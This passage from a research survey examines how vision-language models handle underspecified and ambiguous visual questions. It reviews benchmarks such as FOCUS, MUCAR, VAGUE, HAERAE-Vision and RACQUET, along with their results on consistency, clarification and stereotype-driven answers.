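| LoRA, layers 15–19 | about the same on balanced tests | higher | not measured |
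| Test-time adjustment | slightly higher for most models | much higher | not measured |
| Accuracy and consistency rewards | much higher | much higher | indirect evidence only |
| Training on rewordings | higher | higher | not measured |
| Skeleton-and-Strategy Prompting | higher on negated questions | not measured | not measured |

The rewards have the strongest combined results for accuracy and agreement. The gain on V\*Bench suggests that the model also got better at finding visual details, but Jing and colleagues don't report what happens when the image is missing or replaced.

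Fan and colleagues come closest to measuring all three. They trained eight extra tokens that are added to a yes/no or multiple-choice question to make the model's attention more like it is when the question is open-ended. Answers generally became more consistent across formats, the relevant region received more attention, and accuracy on V\* rose by 0.4 to 3.0 points for five models. When the tokens were trained without the attention objective, Qwen2.5-VL-7B did slightly worse on V\* than with no extra tokens. But some scores on other benchmarks fell, and more attention to a region doesn't prove that the answer depends on it.

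The image swaps that Lotfinia and colleagues used would be a better check on a remedy. If the remedy works by strengthening a language prior, the model will change its answer less often when the question is reworded, but also less often when a new X-ray makes the opposite answer correct.

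## What it means for a question to be underspecified

The consistency tests described so far assume that each question has one correct answer. "What color is the bus?" has no single correct answer when asked about the photograph of the three buses. A question is underspecified when its words convey only part of the information needed to answer it as the asker intends. The idea comes from linguistics, and Pezzelle (2023), in *Dealing with Semantic Underspecification in Multimodal NLP*, applied it to models that combine language and images.

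Pezzelle's opening example is "They put the flowers there." The sentence leaves out who "they" are and where the flowers went. A listener in the same room can follow the speaker's nod to a vase of tulips on the windowsill and work out the missing details.

Pezzelle argues that underspecification is a useful feature of language. Words such as "they", "here" and "this" fit many situations, so speakers can get by with a limited vocabulary. They also save effort, because it is harder for a speaker to spell out every detail than for a listener to fill in the gaps.

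The argument holds only if the listener can work out what the question leaves out. Someone who looks at a photograph of people playing an unusual sport and asks "What are they doing?" has asked a good question, because the photograph shows who "they" are. The photograph of the three buses, however, doesn't show which bus the asker means.

### An early test with CLIP

Pezzelle tested CLIP, a 2021 model that scores how well a text matches an image. CLIP doesn't answer questions, so the test used descriptions. Pezzelle took 495 human-written descriptions of 100 photographs, kept the 100 descriptions with the highest scores, and wrote up to six less specific versions of each. These are the scores for one photograph:

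| What changed | Description | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | "The woman is standing above the two packed suitcases." | 0.86 |
| Quantity | "The woman is standing above some packed suitcases." | 0.83 |
| Gender | "The person is standing above the two packed suitcases." | 0.76 |
| Gender and number | "They are standing above the two packed suitcases." | 0.74 |
| Location | "The woman is standing here." | 0.55 |
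| Object | "The woman is standing above this." | 0.49 |
| Everything | "They are doing something here." | 0.46 |

On average, changing the subject to "they" lowered the score by about 0.16, and replacing the whole sentence with "They are doing something here" lowered it by about 0.40. A second test compared the score of this vague sentence with the scores of ten descriptions of other photographs. For 82 of the 100 photographs, at least one unrelated description scored higher.

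These results look worse for CLIP than they are. Pezzelle had picked the originals for their high scores, so almost any change was likely to lower those scores. The figure of 82 also depends on having ten unrelated descriptions as competitors. If each had an independent 16% chance of winning, at least one would win for about 82% of photographs.

Still, CLIP often scored a false sentence above a true one, which it shouldn't do. Pezzelle suggests that the model gives higher scores to descriptions that mention visible things, whether or not the whole sentence is true. Because CLIP was judging descriptions, this doesn't show whether a model that answers questions can fill in what the asker left out. Choi, Son and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *What Users Leave Unsaid* and found that models scored 8 to 22 points higher on real users' questions after a rewrite stated the missing information.

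### Underspecification and its neighbors

The first two rows of the table show forms of underspecification. The other rows show separate problems that can also leave a visual question without a single clear answer.

| Problem | Example | Why there is no single clear answer |
|---|---|---|
| Referential ambiguity | "What color is the bus?" | The image shows three buses. |
| Unstated kind of answer | "Where is the bus going?" | The asker may want a direction or a destination. |
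| Lexical ambiguity | "How many cranes are there?" | The harbor in the image has both birds and lifting machines. |
| Syntactic ambiguity | "Is the woman pointing at the man with the umbrella?" | The man may have the umbrella, or the woman may be pointing with it. |
| Vagueness | "Is the bus crowded?" | There is no sharp line between crowded and not crowded. |
| False presupposition | "Who is driving the yellow bus?" | There is no yellow bus. |
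| Unanswerability | "What is the driver's name?" | The question is clear, but the image doesn't show the answer. |

Lexical and syntactic ambiguity come from the language itself. "Crane" has two dictionary meanings, and the umbrella question has two grammatical structures, so a reader can list the readings without seeing an image. "Bus" has the same meaning for all three buses, so a reader needs the image to see which buses the question could refer to.

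An image can often settle a syntactic ambiguity. Bernardi and Pezzelle give an example from Winograd's program, "Put the blue pyramid on the block in the box", where the scene shows which reading makes sense. *LaViSA* (2026) tests models on 1,503 examples in which they have to choose the reading of an ambiguous sentence that matches a generated image.

A question can be vague even when no information is missing. Two people may know which bus the question is about and how many passengers are on it, and still disagree about whether the bus is crowded.

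Each problem calls for a different reply. A model should correct a false presupposition and state when the image doesn't show the answer. If the question could refer to several buses, the model can ask which one the person means or describe them all.

An underspecified question can also have a false presupposition. Testoni, Plank and Fernández (2024) note in their paper on *RACQUET*, a set of ambiguous questions about images, that "the" with a singular noun presupposes that only one such thing exists. "What color is the bus?" therefore has a false presupposition when the image shows three buses.

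Researchers also use the terms differently. *Who is the richest club in the championship?* (Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle, 2026) calls a question underspecified whenever its interpretation can't be determined without more context. This includes lexical ambiguity, as when "the Giants" could be a football or a baseball team, and vagueness, as in a request for the "best" smartwatches.

*Why Did the Chicken Cross the Road?* uses "visual underspecification" to mean missing evidence in the image, which the table calls unanswerability. Its example is the question "Where is the white wine bottle?", to which one annotator replied "not visible". Because papers use these terms differently, one paper's count of "underspecified" or "ambiguous" questions may not be comparable with another's.

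### Counting the possible referents

There is a simple formal test for referential ambiguity. Cecchinato, Inadumi and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Isn't Resolving*, use it for instructions to robots, such as a request for "the mug" when there are two. Let $B(I)$ be the candidate regions of image $I$ and $u$ the expression to interpret. The test collects every region that fits the expression:

$$R(u, I) = \{\, b \in B(I) : b \text{ fits } u \,\}.$$

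The expression is ambiguous if this set has more than one member and unambiguous if it has exactly one. In the photograph of the three buses, "the bus" matches all three and "the blue bus" matches one. "The yellow bus" matches none, so the set is empty. The definition doesn't cover this case, which corresponds to a false presupposition.

*Acknowledging Focus Ambiguity in Visual Questions* (Chen, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) applied the same idea to 5,500 visual questions. For most, annotators marked every region the question could be about, and the number of regions determined the label. The 2,437 ambiguous questions had a median of three regions each.

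The regions to count are the ones the question refers to, which aren't always the ones that contain the answer. For "What is above the mirror?", one counts the mirrors, not the things above them. The two sets of regions differed for 131 of 165 ambiguous questions that Chen and colleagues found in existing datasets.

A question can be ambiguous under this test without confusing anyone. If one bus fills the foreground and another is a speck on the horizon, both fit the question, but the asker almost certainly means the near one. If the question is what color the bus is and every bus in the image is red, "red" is correct whichever bus the asker means.

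When a question uses a plural, a tester has to count the group as one region, because "What color are the buses?", asked about an image of three buses, refers to all three together. It can also be unclear what counts as a region. Chen and colleagues give the example "What is in the picture?", where "the picture" could mean the whole image or a painting that appears in it.

The test can also miss an underspecified question. VQA v2 includes a photograph with the question "Where is the bus going?" One annotator answered "station" and another "around corner". If the annotators had the same bus in mind, the set has one member and the question counts as unambiguous under the test. But one annotator gave a destination and the other a direction, and both answers could be true of the same journey. The question does not specify which kind of answer the asker wants.

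*Why Did the Chicken Cross the Road?* explains such cases with a theory of questions by the linguists Jeroen Groenendijk and Martin Stokhof. On this theory, the meaning of a question is a way of dividing up the possibilities, and each complete answer picks out one part. If someone asks what kind of shirt is in a photograph, a person who answers "blue" has divided shirts by color, while a person who answers "child's" has divided them into children's and adults'. Both people mean the same shirt, so counting the shirts in the photograph wouldn't show that they interpreted the question differently.

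### Disagreement among annotators as evidence

Another way to find underspecified questions is to look for those that people answer differently. Bhattacharya and colleagues found that ambiguity was the most common reason for differing answers. Of their questions, 29,921 came from blind people who had taken a photograph with a phone and recorded a question about it. The other 15,034 came from VQA v2, where sighted workers wrote the questions.

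Ambiguity, synonyms and different levels of detail were the three most common causes in both groups. Poor image quality was a cause for 23.8% of the blind users' questions but only 2.6% of the others. Difficulty was a cause for about 3% of the blind users' questions and about 12% of the others.

When the blind users' questions were ambiguous, it was often because they asked "What is this?" about a photograph of several things. In one case, the answers included "store", "shopping area" and "shopping cart". Someone who can't see the scene may not know that "this" could refer to more than one thing.

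Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern in their 165 ambiguous questions. In 77 of the 91 questions from VQA v2, the image showed several things of the same kind, such as several mirrors. In 66 of the 74 from blind users, the image showed different kinds of things that a general word such as "this" could refer to.

Disagreement among answers is an imperfect sign that a question is ambiguous, because the causes of disagreement tend to occur together. In Bhattacharya and colleagues' study, more than 55% of the questions had three causes of disagreement. If people answer "money", "currency" and "10 dollar bill", for example, they may be using synonyms, choosing different levels of detail, or unsure what the asker wants to know.

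Estimates of how common ambiguity is therefore vary widely. Bhattacharya and colleagues found it in 81.3% of questions with differing answers, while Chen and colleagues found it in 3.7% (165 of 4,440) of questions from the same two sources. Chen and colleagues counted only referential ambiguity, whereas the earlier study counted any question and image with more than one valid reading.

For *Why Did the Chicken Cross the Road?*, the researchers tried to separate ambiguity from other disagreement. They started with VQA v2 questions that workers in the earlier study had labelled ambiguous, and proceeded in three steps:

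1. Software grouped similar answers and gave priority to questions whose answers fell into groups of similar size, since a lone odd answer is often just a mistake.
2. An annotator decided whether the answers responded to different underlying questions.
3. If they did, the annotator sorted the answers by underlying question and made a small edit to the original question for each group, so that it fitted only that group's answers.

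For "What kind of flowers are these?", one group of answers contained "daisy" and "hydrangea", and its new question asked about the species. The other group contained "purple", and its new question asked about the color.

The annotators judged 307 of 1,249 questions ambiguous, about a quarter, even though earlier workers had labelled the whole pool ambiguous and the software had favored likely cases. After cleaning, the dataset had 241 questions with 629 rewritten versions. It probably leaves out some real ambiguities, because people who have settled on one reading find it hard to see another. In a pilot, pairs of annotators agreed on which questions were ambiguous only 73.5% of the time on average.

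A separate check on 100 examples indicates that the questions kept in the dataset could be read in two ways. When people saw the original question, they accepted answers from two different groups about equally often. When they saw a version rewritten for one group, they accepted the other group's answer much less often.

The most common sources of ambiguity in the dataset were questions about location, questions about kind and questions with several possible choices. For instance, "Where is the fan?" got the answers "on table" and "left side of counter in kitchen". Counting the objects a question could refer to would miss many of these cases, including this one, since there is only one fan.

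### When different answers are both true

Underspecification complicates the measurement of consistency. Suppose a tester asks "What color is the bus?" and "What is the color of the bus?" in separate conversations about the photograph of two red buses and a blue one. Four imaginary models, none of which ever makes a false statement, would get very different conflict rates:

| What the model does | Conflict rate | Do its replies reveal that there is a choice? |
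|---|---|---|
| Picks a bus at random each time | 44% | no |
| Always picks the largest bus | 0% | no |
| Always describes all three buses | 0% | yes |
| Describes all three for one wording and asks "Which bus?" for the other | 100% | yes |

The first model says "red" with a probability of 2/3 and "blue" with a probability of 1/3, so two of its answers differ 44% of the time ($2 \times \frac{2}{3} \times \frac{1}{3}$). "Red" and "blue" contradict each other only if they describe the same bus, and the two questions don't require that. A consistency score that compares only the answers still counts them as a conflict. The conflict would be more serious within a single conversation, because people normally expect "the bus" to keep referring to the same one.

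Referential ambiguity probably accounts for little of the inconsistency in published tests. If 3.7% of a benchmark's questions were ambiguous and a model gave conflicting answers to 44% of those, they would add only 1.6 percentage points to the conflict rate. In *MM-R³*, by comparison, GPT-4o's answers to reworded questions disagreed 39% of the time. Questions that leave the kind of answer open could add more, but there is no good estimate of how many the rewording benchmarks contain.

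A rewording can also fill in the missing information. Rewording "Where is the bus going?" as "What is the bus's destination?" rules out "around the corner" as an answer. A model that changes its answer after this rewording has responded correctly to a narrower question. People who check whether rewordings are equivalent may miss this if they thought of only one reading of the original.

The second model in the table has the opposite problem. It gets a perfect consistency score but never indicates that the question is underspecified. Real models show a similar tendency. When three of the models that Testoni and colleagues tested described a single object, they chose the largest or most central one in 76% to 78% of cases, compared with 45% to 52% for a random choice. A model that relies on size or position will probably choose the same bus for every wording, so rewording the question won't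 show whether it detected the other two.

Stable answers don't show that a question is ambiguous, either. *Causal Understanding by LLMs* (2025), a text-only study, suggests that a question may be inherently ambiguous if models give the same wrong answer to most of its paraphrases. By this criterion, 60% to 75% of its questions might be ambiguous, depending on the model. A stable "wrong" answer can be the right answer to another reading of the question, as when the answer key has "blue" but the model always describes a red bus. But models also often repeat genuine mistakes, as described earlier.

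A tester can distinguish underspecification from model inconsistency by specifying which bus the question is about. If a model's answers vary across wordings of "What color is the bus?" but not across wordings of "What color is the bus on the left?", the missing information is the likely cause. If they vary just as much when the question specifies the bus, the model is inconsistent.

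## Underspecified questions that the image can settle

Suppose only the blue bus in the photograph of the three buses has its doors open. Someone who asks "Can I get on?" hasn't said which bus they mean, but the photograph makes it clear. A model that replied "Which bus?" would waste their time. It should find the missing information in the image, or in knowledge it shares with the person asking, and then answer.

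A model may also score low on a test of this ability because it misreads the image, or because it understands the question but does not know the answer.

### Sentences with two readings

Zhou, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *FOCUS*, built 2,000 pairs of an ambiguous sentence and a generated image that shows one of its two readings. The sentences have six kinds of ambiguity:

| Source of the ambiguity | Sentence | What the image settles |
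|---|---|---|
| Pronoun | "The boy held the cup and the pen. It is white." | which of the two is white |
| "And" | "The girl held the black bag and pen." | whether the pen is black too |
| Omitted words | "The girl is looking at the clock, also the man." | whether the man is looking or being looked at |
| Number of things | "The woman and the boy held a book." | whether there are one or two books |
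| Prepositional phrase | "The boy left the girl with tears." | who was crying |
| Verb phrase | "The man looked at the girl walking on the street." | who was walking |

Zhou and colleagues call these sentences strongly underspecified because only the image can settle what they mean. The dataset also has weakly underspecified sentences, whose meaning common sense can usually settle. In "the fish ate the worm because it was tasty", for example, "it" must be the worm.

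Each pair comes with two questions, one for each reading. For the sentence about the book, one question is whether the two people shared a single book, and the other is whether each had their own. The model can answer "yes", "no" or "unsure", and it scores only if it gets both questions right. A model that always answers "yes" therefore scores zero, and one that picks "yes" or "no" at random scores 25%.

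There are two controls. One replaces the image with a blank one. The other keeps the image and the questions but removes the sentence, which should make no difference to a model with good vision, because the image alone contains the answer. The table shows how often each model got both questions right for the strongly underspecified sentences:

| | Sentence and image | Image only | Sentence and blank image |
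|---|---|---|---|
| CogVLM | 59.7% | 68.5% | 20.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 55.6% | 48.9% | 11.3% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 52.0% | 63.6% | 16.0% |
| MoE-LLaVA | 36.1% | 47.5% | 22.8% |
| Qwen2-VL | 29.0% | 42.3% | 3.5% |
| InstructBLIP | 0.8% | 3.9% | 1.1% |

Every model except InstructBLIP did much better with the real image than with a blank one, so they were using the image. But most of their failures had little to do with the ambiguous sentence. CogVLM failed on 40.3% of the pairs with the sentence and on 31.5% without it. Removing the sentence also eliminated only about a fifth to a quarter of the failures for LLaVA-NeXT, MoE-LLaVA and Qwen2-VL. GPT-4o mini did better with the sentence than without it, which Zhou and colleagues can't explain.

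Between 88% and nearly 100% of the failures, depending on the model, were inconsistent pairs of answers, such as "yes" both to a question about the same book and to one about different books. *FOCUS* is therefore partly another test of consistency between related questions. Five of the six models were at least 97% accurate when asked whether an object was present, so the failures aren't a matter of failing to detect the objects.

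Adding an ambiguous sentence lowered the scores of four open models by 9 to 13 points. In one example, the sentence was "The boy looked at the girl drinking the milk" and the image showed the boy drinking. Most models answered that the girl was drinking, though they correctly identified the boy without the sentence. That is the more natural reading of the sentence, so they seem to have relied more on the words than on the image.

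Adding any text to the prompt could also cause some of the drop. A comparison with a fully specified sentence, such as "The boy, who was drinking the milk, looked at the girl", would separate the two effects. Zhou and colleagues wrote sentences like this to generate the images but didn't use them as a control.

The effect was mixed for weakly underspecified sentences. GPT-4o mini scored higher with the sentence (59.1%) than without it (40.1%), probably because these sentences point to the right answer. The model chose the sensible reading 49.1% of the time even with a blank image.

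The blank image also shows whether a model detects that it lacks information. GPT-4o mini answered "unsure" to both questions for 41.2% of the strongly underspecified sentences, Qwen2-VL for 25.9%, and the other four models for at most 3.1%. Zhou and colleagues treat inconsistent answers as a weaker sign that a model has recognized the ambiguity, but a model that answers "yes" to everything would also be inconsistent on every pair. With a blank image, CogVLM was inconsistent on 58.3% of pairs and matched each reading on 20.8%, which is close to what coin flips would produce.

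The test questions can be ambiguous too. Among CogVLM's errors that didn't involve inconsistency, 77% came from questions about whether two people had "the same" thing. If a girl and a man wear identical headphones, "yes" is a reasonable answer, but it counts as wrong.

### One text with several images

*MMA* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026) has 261 multiple-choice questions, each pairing one ambiguous text with two images. The images suggest different answers, as in VQA v2, but in *MMA* the image also settles what the text means.

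*MUCAR* (Wang, Kang and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to 1,278 items in Chinese, English and Malay. One item pairs the text "The chicken is ready to eat" with the question of what the chicken, or whoever is about to have a meal, will eat. The answer is chicken feed if the image shows a hungry bird and chicken if it shows a cooked one.

In 372 of the items, the image is ambiguous as well. One text reads "My wife and I met a couple on the boat", and the question is which woman in the picture is the wife. This can only be answered by using the text and the picture together.

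GPT-4o answered 60.1% of all items correctly, but got every item right in only 35.0% of groups. For the items where the image was also ambiguous, the figures were 53.2% and 21.7%. A compressed version of InternVL2.5 with only 8 billion parameters had the best overall result, 63.3%. *MUCAR* describes a substantial gap between model and human performance, but its main results table lists only models.

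GPT-4o did better when prompted to identify the ambiguity and then list evidence that could settle it before answering. Its accuracy on *MMA* rose from 72% to 84%, and the share of *MUCAR* groups it got entirely right rose from 32.4% to 44.9%. (The starting figure differs slightly from the one above because it comes from a separate run.) An ordinary step-by-step prompt lowered both scores. Evidently, GPT-4o could settle some of these ambiguities only when told to look for them.

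### Indirect requests

People also don't always say what they want. *VAGUE* (Nam, Ahn and colleagues, 2024) tests this with 1,677 images from films, online clips and first-person video. A speaker outside the picture makes a sarcastic, joking or idiomatic remark to someone in it, and the model chooses what the speaker wants from four options. For a picture of a parking lot, the options include moving a sedan because it blocks a fire hydrant and moving it because it is in a handicapped spot, and the model can tell which reason is right only from the picture.

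The three wrong options each correspond to a different mistake. One takes the remark literally, one fits a different scene, and one involves an object that isn't in the picture. On a sample of 400 items, the results were:

| | Correct | Took it literally | Wrong scene | Absent object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 94.0% | 4 | 12 | 8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 72.3% | 60 | 39 | 12 |
| GPT-4o | 62.3% | 63 | 61 | 27 |
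| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 41.0% | 183 | 43 | 10 |

People answered far more accurately than every model, so the images do contain enough information. Nam and colleagues conclude that the models mainly fail at reasoning about what they see, because the most common error was taking the remark literally. That conclusion describes LLaVA-OneVision well, but GPT-4o chose the literal option only 63 times, compared with 88 times for the two options that don't fit the picture.

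On the film scenes, GPT-4o scored 46.4% with no image, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. GPT-4o had written the remarks and the options, which may have helped it guess. It scored 65.1% with the image and 69.5% when it wrote a short caption and answered from that alone. The remark was just as indirect in both cases, so the gain came from putting the picture into words. Most of the open models did worse with captions than with images.

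### Real questions from Korean forums

The people who built these tests wrote or selected the ambiguities deliberately. Choi and colleagues instead started with questions that people had posted online with a photograph or screenshot. Their benchmark, HAERAE-Vision, published in January 2026, kept fewer than 1% of them:

| Step | Questions left |
|---|---|
| Collect questions, images and answers from nine Korean platforms | 86,052 |
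| Remove unsafe, subjective and time-sensitive questions | 43,381 |
| Remove questions that older models answered well | 5,360 |
| Remove questions that don't need the image | 1,040 |
| Remove faulty questions after review by people | 653 |

The difficulty step dropped any question for which the answers from GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 had an average overlap above 0.6 with the forum's answer. Gemini 2.0 Flash answered questions with and without their images to check whether the images were needed.

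A language model then turned each forum answer into a checklist of one to five criteria. GPT-5 Mini grades each response, giving 1 for each criterion met, 0.5 for each partly met and 0 for the rest. If question $i$ has $m_i$ criteria and the response scores $r_{ij}$ on criterion $j$, the overall score for $N$ questions is

$$S = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{1}{m_i} \sum_{j=1}^{m_i} r_{ij}.$$

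A response that fully meets three of four criteria and partly meets the fourth gets 87.5% for that question. The overall score is therefore the average credit per question, and the share of fully correct responses is lower. When people rated 250 of GPT-5 Mini's gradings, agreement was high (a correlation of 0.82). In some of the gradings they disputed, GPT-5 Mini had given credit for matching keywords.

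GPT-5.1 also wrote an explicit version of each question, with access to the image and web search, and three people checked these rewrites. For example, one original question, posted with a screenshot, was "Are there more besides those 3 baby dragons?" In the rewrite, the question is whether the game Genshin Impact has more dragons to find beyond the three in a quest from a character called Parkatin.

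To answer the original question, a model has to recognize the game, work out which quest the screenshot shows, and understand that "more" means more dragons to find. It then has to know how many dragons the quest has. The rewritten question leaves only the last step, and it includes names the model can search for.

Another person had taken a hook off the ceiling and asked how to remove the part that was left. In the rewrite, that part is a metal fitting from a white hook hanger on the ceiling. Those details are visible in the photograph, so the rewrite mostly describes the picture.

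### Scores with rewriting and web search

Choi and colleagues tested 45 models on the original questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest, at 48.5%, followed by GPT-5 at 48.0%. The best open model, a 235-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL, scored 38.4%. These models all date from 2025 or earlier, so the best models of late 2026 would probably score higher.

The table shows the results for the four models with published scores on both the Korean questions and a smaller English set:

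| | Original | Original with web search | Rewrite | Rewrite with web search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48.0% | 55.6% | 57.6% | 59.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48.5% | not reported | 56.7% | not reported |
| GPT-5 Mini | 45.2% | 51.1% | 53.0% | 56.7% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 21.2% | not reported | 43.0% | not reported |

Rewriting helped GPT-5 Nano by far the most, roughly doubling its score. For GPT-5, rewriting added 9.6 points and web search added 7.6. Choi and colleagues conclude that search can't make up for what the user leaves out. "How do I do this?" gives a model nothing useful to search for until it recognizes what "this" is.

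However, GPT-5.1 had already used web search to check names for the rewrites, so the "rewrite" column includes some of the benefit of searching. This may be why further searches added only 2 to 4 points. The difference between rewriting and searching is only about 2 points for both models, which could be chance on 653 questions.

### What the rewriting gain measures

Choi and colleagues infer that much of the difficulty comes from underspecified wording "instead of model capability". Even if the gains from rewriting are taken at face value, most of the difficulty remains. GPT-5 missed 52.0 points on the original questions, and rewriting them recovered 9.6 of those points, or 18%. For the other three models in the table, rewriting recovered between 14% and 28% of the missed points. In their error analysis of six models, 19% of responses to the original questions and 28% of responses to the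 rewrites received full marks.

Working out what a vague question means is itself a capability, so the contrast between wording and capability is also misleading. Someone on the forum had answered each question from the same words and picture. Models differ greatly in this ability too. GPT-5 scored higher on the original questions than GPT-5 Nano did on the rewrites.

The rewrites do part of this work for the model. The instructions for writing them require that someone could answer them without seeing the image, so they have to state the essential visual details. The captions in *VAGUE* show that stating visual details can help even when the user's request stays the same. Choi and colleagues don't report models' scores on the rewrites without the images, which would show how much of the necessary visual information the rewrites supply.

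Some rewrites may give away part of the answer. The instructions forbid GPT-5.1 from answering the question but allow it to use names implied by the "associated answer". In one case, a dog had torn something off a wall, and the owner asked in Korean where to buy "this kind of thing". One of the two listed criteria is whether the response identifies it as a wooden skirting board. If a rewrite replaced "this kind of thing" with "skirting board", a model could meet that criterion by repeating the question. A grader that sometimes gives credit for matching keywords would make this problem worse.

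The difficulty filter may also have enlarged the gain. It removed questions that older models answered well in their original wording, but Choi and colleagues didn't filter the rewrites in the same way. As the consistency tests showed, a model may fail on one wording and succeed on another with the same meaning. Some questions probably remained only because the older models happened to fail on the original wording, and almost any new wording would raise scores on those. The effect should be weaker for the newer models in the table than for the three used in the filter. Researchers could measure it with a second set of rewrites that changed the wording but added no information.

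The English results fit this explanation. Choi and colleagues put questions from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, through the same steps and tested four models on 100 of them. Rewriting raised scores by only 3.2 to 6.6 points, and GPT-5 Nano gained the least instead of the most. The difficulty filter had removed 5% of the English questions that reached it, compared with 88% of the Korean ones.

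Another explanation, from Choi and colleagues, is that the Korean questions depend more on local knowledge. About 24% of them require knowledge of Korean products, institutions or conventions. One photograph shows orange bags beside a rural road, which Korean drivers would recognize as sandbags for winter snow. Models called them road safety markers or wasp traps. According to the error analysis, missing cultural knowledge was the main cause of 19.0% of the errors that remained after rewriting in Korean, but only 2.7% in English. Both explanations could be true.

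The error analysis supports the claim about wording less than it seems to. Errors labelled "lack of explicitness" fell from 84.3% to 69.7% after rewriting, which Choi and colleagues take as direct confirmation that rewriting removes ambiguity. But the label means the response left out facts on the checklist, and a model can leave out a fact because it lacks the information, however clear the question is.

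However, people had already edited some unclear questions during the review, so the "original" versions may be clearer than what users typed. For those questions, vague wording could do more harm than the benchmark measures.

The results show that models answer better when someone else first works out what the question is about, and that weaker models benefit more, at least in Korean. They don't show how much of the gain comes from filling in what the user left unsaid and how much comes from describing the image, supplying names or just rewording the question.

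A system can also use information outside the image to fill in what a user left out. *IntentLens* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) does this for recommendations. In its example, someone points a camera at a dish in a café and asks for something with a similar "vibe" that is cheaper and better for a quick lunch nearby. The image shows the style of the food but not the person's budget, so the system also uses their past choices and reviews of the places it might recommend.

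## Underspecified questions that the image cannot settle

When a question fits several things in an image and nothing shows which one the asker means, as with the three buses, a tester can't specify a single correct answer. An accurate answer about only one of them can still do harm. Chen and colleagues give the example of a blind person who asks "What is the cleaning product?" about a photograph of window cleaner and dish soap. If a model mentions only the window cleaner, the person could wash dishes with it.

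Tests of such questions therefore grade whether a model gives the kind of response that best suits the question and image. *AQuA* (2026) sorts questions into four levels, each with its own best response. A clear question needs a direct answer. So does "What toppings are on this?" when a hot dog is the only thing in the picture that could have toppings. If there are several plausible candidates, the model should give an answer for each. If there are too many, as with "What shape is this furniture?" in a room full of sofas, tables and desks, it should ask which one the person means.

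### Three kinds of response

Testoni and colleagues built *RACQUET* to compare how people and models respond to such questions. Its main part has 500 questions about 373 photographs. One researcher wrote the questions and the others checked them. Each question could have at most ten candidates, and their answers had to differ. The largest candidate could be at most 50% bigger than the next largest, so that none was the obvious choice. About half the questions are about simple properties such as color or clothing.

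The researchers sort responses into three classes, which they illustrate with a picture of two red buses and a blue one:

| Class | Response to "What color is the bus?" |
|---|---|
| Explicit | "Which bus are you talking about?" or a description of all three |
| Implicit | "The bus in the middle is blue" |
| High risk | "The bus is red" |

An implicit response covers only one bus but specifies which, so the asker may realize that there are others. A high-risk response gives no hint that other buses exist.

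Llama 3 70B, a text-only model, assigned the classes from the question and response. On 50 responses, its agreement with two people was 0.94 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A model that was also given the image agreed with people less, at 0.67.

A grader without the image can't tell whether a description is true. Testoni and colleagues read about 50 responses per model and found them generally accurate, but responses aren't always accurate. *AmbiSteer* (Riedler, Antonelli and colleagues, 2026) got three open models of about 8 billion parameters to list the candidates in *AQuA* images. A person then checked 50 of each model's responses to ambiguous questions. Between 26 and 31 covered several candidates and described them correctly, while another 9 to 16 covered several but contained factual errors. A test that grades only the kind of response would give both groups full credit.

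### How people and models responded

Four people each answered 25 of the *RACQUET* questions, and 91% of their responses were explicit. About half of these asked which object the question meant, and the other half described several objects. They also answered 25 clear questions about the same images, all of them directly.

Testoni and colleagues tested eight models from 2023 and 2024, with sampling turned off. GPT-4o had the highest share of explicit responses, at 43.3%. More than 79% of the responses from the LLaVA models and Qwen-VL-Chat were high risk. Molmo 7B-D, a small open model, had the fewest high-risk responses, at 17.1%, so it may be safer for someone who mainly wants to avoid being misled. When models acknowledged the ambiguity, they described several objects and never asked which one the person meant.

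The gap between 91% and 43.3% probably overstates the difference between people and GPT-4o. People read instructions saying that some questions might be hard to understand without context and that the conversation could continue after their reply, while the models received only the question. Still, the instructions didn't lead people to ask for clarification when a question was clear.

The researchers also added a sentence inviting three of the models to ask for more information. Explicit responses became more common for GPT-4o and LLaVA-34B but less common for Molmo 7B-D, and almost all of them still described several objects. On 50 clear questions, the added sentence didn't cause unnecessary questions or lists.

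Asking for step-by-step reasoning made the final answers worse, with at most 16.1% of them explicit for any of the three models. Yet 69% of GPT-4o's responses mentioned several candidates in the reasoning. One question was about the color of "the airplane's tail" in a photograph of three airplanes. GPT-4o noted that one tail was blue and two were red, and that the question didn't specify an airplane. It then chose the center one as the most prominent and answered "red". Without the step-by-step instruction, it had answered "blue".

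The prompt may have contributed to this, because its instruction to reason "before providing the final answer" suggests that there is only one answer. A reader of the whole response would also learn about the other airplanes, so the omission matters most when an app shows or reads out only the final answer.

### The largest or most central object

Models that described a single object chose the largest or the most central one about three quarters of the time, compared with about half for a random choice. Testoni and colleagues measured this by drawing a box around every candidate and using image-segmentation software to match each response to a box. The random figure is high because the largest and most central objects can be different, and either one counts. If they differ in an image of three buses, a random choice picks one of them two thirds of the time.

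The measured preference could be slightly overstated, because a response such as "The jacket is blue" gives the segmentation software little information, and the software may itself favor large or central objects.

The researchers also tested 45 generated images showing two people of similar size at similar distances from the center. When asked "What is the person wearing?", GPT-4o and Molmo 7B-D gave explicit responses in all but one case, while LLaVA-34B did so for about a quarter of the images. Results were similar on 20 real photographs that the researchers had selected and cropped to control size and position.

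This suggests that GPT-4o and Molmo are less likely to choose one candidate when none stands out. But the word "person" may also have contributed to the result. In the main test, both models gave mostly explicit responses to questions about "the person", and about half as many when the question used a word such as "woman" or "kid". The generated images also had only two candidates, which are easy to describe in one sentence.

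### "The assertive person"

The second part of *RACQUET* tests whether models fall back on stereotypes when they miss an ambiguity. It uses the same 45 images, which Testoni and colleagues generated with DALL-E 3 because suitable real photographs are hard to find. The two people in each image differ in gender, ethnicity or disability and wear T-shirts of different colors. Each of the 240 questions has the form "What is the assertive person wearing?", with an adjective that earlier research linked to a stereotype of one of the two groups.

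Nothing in the images shows who is assertive, so the adjective doesn't help identify anyone. A good response would describe both people or ask which one the question refers to. When the question said only "the person", GPT-4o and Molmo nearly always described both people. With an adjective added, they and LLaVA-34B usually described one person, in most cases the one who fitted the stereotype. On the gender questions, however, Molmo chose the person who fitted the stereotype only slightly more often than the other.

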